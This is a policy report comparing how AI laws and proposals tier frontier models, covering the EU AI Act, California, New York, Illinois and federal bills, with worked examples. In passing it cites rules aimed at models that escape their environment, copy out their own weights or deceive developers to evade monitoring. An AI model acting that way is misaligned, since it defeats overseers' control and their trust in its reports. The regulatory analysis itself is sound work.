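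ControlAI would also ban some capabilities regardless of compute. No system could surpass human intelligence at general tasks, escape its designated environment, or improve other AI systems. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licenses, have its systems deleted and face prosecution. These bans cover small but dangerous models, which CAIP's initial compute test misses. However, they are worded so broadly that the ban on AI that improves AI, read literally, would stop Model A from writing synthetic training data for another model, a common and usually low-risk practice.

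The schemes put the two example models in very different positions:

| Scheme | Model A (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Model B (2.1 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP, 2024 | Registration and monthly tests; permits after a score of 80% | Four permits, if at or near the frontier |
| CAIP, 2025 | Exempt unless the developer spends $1 billion on training | Exempt unless the developer spends $1 billion on training |
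| Gladstone AI's example | Third tier, with approval before training | Fourth tier, which nobody may develop |
| ControlAI | No training license, but the bans apply | Training license, and the bans apply |

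## How does the European Union separate general-purpose from systemic-risk models?

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Developers of the most advanced models, called systemic-risk models, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Neither tier requires a license, but the European Commission can fine a company or have its model recalled. The Commerce Department had neither power under Biden's executive order.

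### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, graded AI systems by use and set no rules for the models inside them. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the member states' governments adopted a position that would have extended some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how to apply them. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 went further and would have imposed binding duties on providers of all foundation models, whatever the model's size, including risk assessment, controls on training data and registration in an EU database.

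Neither draft had tiers for models. Spain, which was chairing the governments' side of the talks, proposed them in October. Its proposal would have placed light duties on developers of all foundation models and heavier duties, including outside testing, on developers of "very capable" ones.

France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down on 10 November. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, with no penalties at first. The French and German governments hoped that two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would compete with OpenAI. The weak point in the joint paper's argument was that a small firm building a product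 on someone else's model would have to answer for flaws that only the model's developer could fix.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties, but the heavy ones apply only to the upper tier. The codes kept a smaller role, as one way for companies to show compliance. The provisional text, in a copy hosted by Algolia, already contained the presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP and the Commission's power to change that threshold. GPT-4 was one of very few models above it at the time, and no European company had announced one.

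### The lower tier

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but this definition is hard to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer the working test described in the first section, which is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academics and nonprofits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

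A model that passes the test can still fall outside the tier if it performs only one kind of task. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even at 10^24 FLOP, as well as models that only play chess or forecast the weather. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences would probably fall outside too, since it produces neither language nor images, although Biden's order specifically covered such models.

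Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who opt out of AI training
- publish a summary of the training content.

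A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

These duties apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market. Offering it through a website, a download or a cloud service counts, and so does using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. Pure research use before release does not count. If Model B's developer used the model only for in-house experiments, the developer would probably have no Article 53 duties, although CAIP's bill would have required a permit just to train the model.

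A foreign developer can also avoid these duties if its terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company takes on the duties.

### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission expects the capability standard to rise as the best models improve.

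The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market or on public health, safety, security or rights, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. So a model enters the tier because it is near the frontier, and its developer then has to find out whether it is dangerous. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argued that the Act turns uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category without resolving it. That seems accurate, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the Act, because it is sensible to require developers to investigate risks that are not yet understood.

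The developer must first classify its own model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, they are expected under the guidelines to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts.

Suppose Model B's developer settles its training plan on 1 February for a run that begins on 1 March. It must notify the Commission by 15 February, reporting 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP (following the guidelines, to two significant figures) and explaining how it made the estimate. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it should keep monitoring its compute during training and after release.

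#### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission advises it to include details of the model's design and training data. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before refusing, it must send the developer a draft decision and hear the developer's reply.

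Suppose a company trained a new model in 2026 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same compute as Llama 3 405B. The model would be at nearly four times the threshold but probably well behind the best models of the year, so the company would have a reasonable case against classifying it as a systemic-risk model. That case would be much harder to make for Model B, which is at 21 times the threshold.

A developer can't use safeguards, such as training its model to refuse dangerous requests, to argue that the model should leave the upper tier. The Commission considers that the risk still exists and that the safeguards are part of managing it. Biden's order had the same rule.

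The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only when it tells the developer that it has accepted them, so companies gain little by filing weak arguments as a delaying tactic. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier on its own initiative. If a developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model, and the duties apply from the date the model met the condition. The developer may also have to pay a fine.

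The other kind of designation covers models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, even if they were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents. For models designated this way, the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer.

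A panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), the panel has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting. So for most of the rules' first year, the Commission could in practice designate models only on its own initiative.

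A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model classified because it met the compute threshold. The developer presents its arguments with the notification, and if competitors later overtake the model, there is no obvious way under the article to remove the classification. Under CAIP's bill, by contrast, a harmless model could return to medium concern once it was no longer near the frontier.

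### Model A near the threshold

Model A, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is far above the threshold for a general-purpose model and at 63% of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines count compute differently at the two thresholds. Only operations that directly update the model's parameters count toward the lower one, but the developer must include nearly everything that added to the model's capabilities when counting toward the higher one. Whether Model A stays in the lower tier therefore depends on how its developer made the training data.

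In the first section's example, a model of the same size generated one trillion of the training tokens, and the total came to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With the permitted error of 30%, the true figure could be almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

Now suppose that Model B wrote the text instead. Each token costs 2 × (500 × 10^9) = 10^12 operations to generate. The result depends on how many samples the developer throws away:

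- If it keeps every sample, Model B generates one trillion tokens at a cost of 10^24 FLOP. Model A's total is 7.3 × 10^24, and it stays in the lower tier.
- If it keeps one sample in ten, Model B generates ten trillion tokens at a cost of 10^25 FLOP. Model A's total is 1.6 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that it belongs in the upper tier.

This makes some sense, because careful selection improves the training data and so makes the model more capable. But the 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP spent on training Model B counts in neither case, although Model A's new abilities come largely from that training. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the data, if it didn't mind competitors using it.

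If a model learned enough from another model to rival the best models while staying below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it as a systemic-risk model. This power to designate is the main advantage of the EU's design over a plain compute threshold, but it depends on officials knowing what smaller models can do.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies train existing models further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the usual kind of further training, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about a third of the original token count, whatever the model's size. For Model A, the threshold is five trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

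A company that passes this mark by modifying a lower-tier model has to document only its own changes and data. If it modifies a systemic-risk model that much, the Commission presumes that the result is also a systemic-risk model, and the company must send its own notification and meet all the upper-tier duties.

If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If Model A's developer kept its compute secret and a customer could not estimate it, the customer would become a provider, with a provider's duties, after modifying the model with about 80 billion tokens instead of five trillion.

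The one-third rule keeps nearly all ordinary users of these models from being classed as providers, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule also misses the modifications that matter most for safety, since someone who removes a model's safeguards with a short retraining run does not become a provider. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the risks of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee those of smaller ones. That is a fair demand of a company that keeps control of its weights, but foreseeing the problem may not help much if the company has already published them.

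### Open-source models

Developers of open-source models in the lower tier do not have to appoint an EU representative or prepare the documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the model, and so does a clause requiring very large companies to get a separate license. Meta's Llama licenses have had such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

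The exemption ends at the upper tier:

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
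| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

If both developers released their weights under suitable licenses, Model A's developer would have two of these duties and Model B's would have all seven. The White House framework of August 2026, by contrast, reportedly exempts open models regardless of capability.

### Upper-tier duties and the Code of Practice

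Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests by people who try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The European Commission counts both the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying out its own parameters as serious incidents.

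These duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the main training run and including everything the developer later does to the model. A company can't avoid them by giving an update a new name.

Article 55 is only a few lines long, so companies needed more detail on how to comply with it. Independent experts, working with developers, academics and campaign groups, drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter, by far the longest, covers only those with systemic risk.

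A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework, and applies it to each model. It must consider at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each systemic risk, the developer decides in advance how much it will accept, using "systemic risk tiers" that resemble the companies' own safety levels. The developer then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The developer sets this out in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on the market.

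The Code sets deadlines for a developer's first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death.

The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this work into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, published in October, includes a detailed checklist because the Commission thought this part of the Code most needed clarification.

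Under the Code, developers still choose their own limits, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their voluntary policies, but a regulator receives the framework and the reports and can challenge them under a binding law. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it had to explain the change only to the public, whereas a signatory that did the same today would have to justify it to the AI Office.

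#### Who signed

By early August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

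A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must tell the AI Office how it complies, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may consider this when setting fines. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, which only formal European standards will do once they exist.

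This is quite different from what France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023. The Code is voluntary and industry helped write it, but a company that ignores it must still meet its legal duty and convince the regulator that it has done so.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

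Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats later updates by the same developer as part of the same model, so this deadline seems to cover new versions of an old model too. If Model B had come out in July 2025, its developer could have kept improving it for two years before having to comply fully, but if it had come out a month later, the duties would have applied at once.

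The AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, went to developers in both tiers. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. He described the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies with complaints about the developer of a model they build on.

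The EU AI Office has modest resources. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. The Code makes a small team's work easier because signatories submit their frameworks and reports without being asked. It helps less with designating smaller models, because officials have to find the evidence themselves.

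#### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses but did not change how models are classified, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's website marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and neither Article 52 nor the text on its *Article 51* page has any such marks.

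The Omnibus centralized some supervision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office already had sole authority over general-purpose models. The Office now also enforces the Act's rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If Model B's developer sold its own software for sorting job applicants, built on Model B, the Office would supervise both the model and the software, but if another company built the software, a national authority would usually supervise it.

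#### Changing the threshold

Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold, up or down, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks or other indicators. It would do so through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts alone but Parliament or the member states can block, normally within three months.

France and Germany want to raise the training-compute threshold. An increase to 10^26 floating-point operations would match the figure in most American laws. It would keep Model B in the systemic-risk tier but remove a model the size of Llama 3 405B and the version of Model A trained on Model B's selected text. The Commission could still designate either of the removed models, but it would have to justify doing so, whereas now the developer has to show that its model doesn't belong in the tier.

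#### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced any designation. The AI Office must have some idea which models are in the tier, since it sent their developers extra questions. But a company choosing a model to build on has to ask the developer which tier the model is in, or guess from an estimate of its training compute.

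## How do California, New York and Illinois grade developers?

The EU's AI Office has to decide which tier a model belongs in, while California, New York and Illinois also consider the company that developed it. In all three states, a company enters the lower tier by using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the upper tier if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California adopted this design after its governor vetoed a bill that graded models.

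### SB 1047's single tier

SB 1047, the 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, had one tier. All its duties for developers applied only to developers of "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At the $3 per H100-hour assumed in an earlier section, 10^26 operations cost about $210 million, so the cost threshold would have excluded a model above the compute threshold only if prices fell by more than half.

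A company could also have entered the tier by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), sets the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and applies it only to models that were already covered. Model B would reach the compute threshold after about ten trillion tokens of further training. From 2027, a state agency would have reset both compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a nine-member board. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

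Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol that covered what other people might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

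Fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Model B cost about $440 million to train, so its developer could have faced fines of up to $44 million and then $132 million.

### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticized how the bill sorted models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used. It would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

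A law addressing the first complaint would need a capability threshold that covered dangerous small models, while one addressing the second would need something like the EU's risk classes for uses. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but didn't propose either approach. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought the state might well have to act without Congress.

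He also commissioned a group of experts to advise on future laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, came out in June 2025. It divided possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of development (including compute), the model's performance, or the model's impact (such as its number of users). It compared them by how early and easily each can be measured and whether outsiders can check the result.

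The experts considered compute the most attractive of the cost measures but thought it worked best combined with others. They were skeptical of generic thresholds based on a developer's size. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to adjust a measure's threshold and to replace the measure if it stopped working. CSIS notes that the report also presented transparency as a way to advance safety research and proposed testing by independent experts.

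### The two tiers of SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized a year earlier, and its upper tier uses revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of what a model can do. But the duties are much lighter, so misclassifying a company does less harm. The developer of a harmless model has to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to build a shutdown system and pay for audits.

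AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because only its own compute counts toward the threshold.

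Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
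- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also:

- publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to its transparency reports and disclose how far outside evaluators took part
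- send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the total. If Model B's developer earned $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the law does not fine it, although an employee can sue over retaliation. The maximum penalty is small even for a large developer, at about 0.2% of what Model B cost to train.

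The law does not require a covered company's safety framework to cover every model it builds. If Model B's developer also trained Model A, its framework would have to cover only Model B. The whistleblower rules are broader and apply to risks from any of the company's foundation models. They would protect an employee of Model B's developer who reported a danger from Model A, but not an employee of a company that had trained only Model A.

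California counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft until someone had been hurt. In the EU, the theft itself is a serious incident. California does require a report, even without any injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

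SB 53 also gives officials less power over the thresholds than SB 1047 would have. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are close to the expert report's.

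### How New York's law changed after it passed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) had one tier, "large developers", which covered those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

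Under that version, a distilled model with capabilities similar to its parent's counted as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million. If Model B's developer had trained Model A on Model B's text and brought it close to Model B's abilities, Model A would have been a frontier model, because its compute cost about $13 million, even though it used only a sixteenth of the compute threshold. A rival that had trained only Model A this way would not have been covered, because it had not spent $100 million.

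Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. It removed the distillation rule, the spending test and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Theft of a model's weights previously counted as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but now counts only if someone dies or is injured.

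Some changes made the law stricter. It now covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 or more, and developers must report on the risks of using their models internally. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Developers' frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it. But the final act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out.

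The largest addition is a registration system. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office accepts the statement without first judging whether a model is safe, so the system falls short of licensing. Unlike California's regulators, the office can write rules that require further reporting.

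New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has neither limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### Annual audits in Illinois

California legislators had also added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, so Illinois became the first state to enact one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they become large frontier developers, whichever is later.

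Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the audits will work. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

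The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act and examines its internal controls. Since the act requires a company to follow its own safety framework, an audit could reveal that the company skipped a promised test. But an auditor could also find full compliance with a weak framework. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors tend to lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers tend to lack auditing experience.

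SB 315 is otherwise similar to the California and New York laws. It also bars cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Trained a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Upper tier | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
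| Duties in both tiers | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Transparency reports, incident reports | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Extra duties in the upper tier | Safety framework, risk summaries | Safety framework, risk summaries, registration every two years, fees | Safety framework, risk summaries, yearly registration, fees, yearly audit |
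| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

### What the public can learn about compliance

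Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, so during 2026 outsiders had to judge compliance mostly from what developers chose to publish. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show how many incidents there were but not which company had them. New York's first report is due in 2028.

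Anyone can partly check whether a developer follows its published framework by comparing it with the risk summaries that accompany a new model, and a developer that violates its own framework is breaking the law. But SB 53 lets a large developer change a threshold in its framework shortly before an assessment, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in July 2026, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days.

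The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let developers choose their own safety tests at first, but a weaker reason to keep incidents confidential, since developers could learn from their competitors' accidents.

### The case for regulating companies

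The fullest argument for grading companies came in July 2025, between the passage of the RAISE Act and the signing of SB 53. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compared drug makers with banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law regulates much of what the bank does. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI developers were more like banks, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring for new jailbreaks and other attacks.

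Some dangers also have little to do with any one model, so rules about individual models would miss them. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that knows about them, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

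Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that regulating companies avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Regular reports on everything the company is building would make that unnecessary. SB 53 takes this approach for internal use by requiring quarterly summaries. Its requirements for releases still depend on whether a model is new or "substantially modified", and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide.

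They would regulate companies that spend above a threshold, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models, so lawmakers would not have to revise the threshold as often. They described a possible intermediate step, a law that uses a model's compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulates those companies' wider conduct. The three state laws roughly fit this description.

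A company could try to evade such a law by dividing the work among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. The state laws partly address this by counting affiliates' revenue.

### Dangerous models from companies with little revenue

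Ball and Ramakrishnan gave more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small for the law to cover. They maintained that the leading developers would still need their own rules, but admitted they had no very good answer for everyone else. They suggested investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature likewise acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require another law.

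A small company that fine-tuned Model A to help design viruses would fall outside both tiers in all three states. No threshold based on company size would cover it. A much lower compute threshold would, but it would also cover many harmless models.

Because the states chose to grade developers by revenue rather than spending, a well-funded company with no revenue avoids the upper-tier duties. Suppose investors give a new company $2 billion, and it spends $440 million training Model B but has nothing to sell yet. Under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, the company would have been a large developer with the full set of duties. Under the final laws it is in the lower tier, so it needs no safety framework and no audit, and in California and New York it faces no civil penalty for failing to report an incident. A retail chain with $600 million in sales that trained the same model would have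 all the upper-tier duties.

Revenue is easy to define, and a company with high revenue can afford to comply and probably has many customers who would be affected by a failure. But training a model above 10^26 operations costs about $210 million at today's prices, so the cost of writing a safety framework is a poor reason to exempt a company that can pay for such a run. That will change if compute becomes much cheaper and small companies start to cross the threshold. For now, a test of revenue *or* training costs would cover most of the frontier developers that a revenue test alone exempts. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires both spending and revenue, so it would still leave out a company that has not sold anything.

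## What tiers do the federal bills of 2025 and 2026 propose?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first major federal bill of this period, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It has a single threshold of 10^26 operations, which applies regardless of company size and which only Congress could change. According to Biometric Update, every developer above the threshold would have to put its system through a Department of Energy testing program before offering it to customers. Model B, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would need the tests and Model A would not, whatever their developers' income.

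In 2026 two House members took the states' approach and graded developers by size.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Much of it concerns other subjects, such as AI lessons in schools and mass layoffs involving AI. Its rules for frontier developers have two tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

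A developer with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. The organization would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Illinois audit checks only whether the developer followed its framework.

Like the revenue tests in the state laws, this one would leave a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell in the lower tier.

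### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

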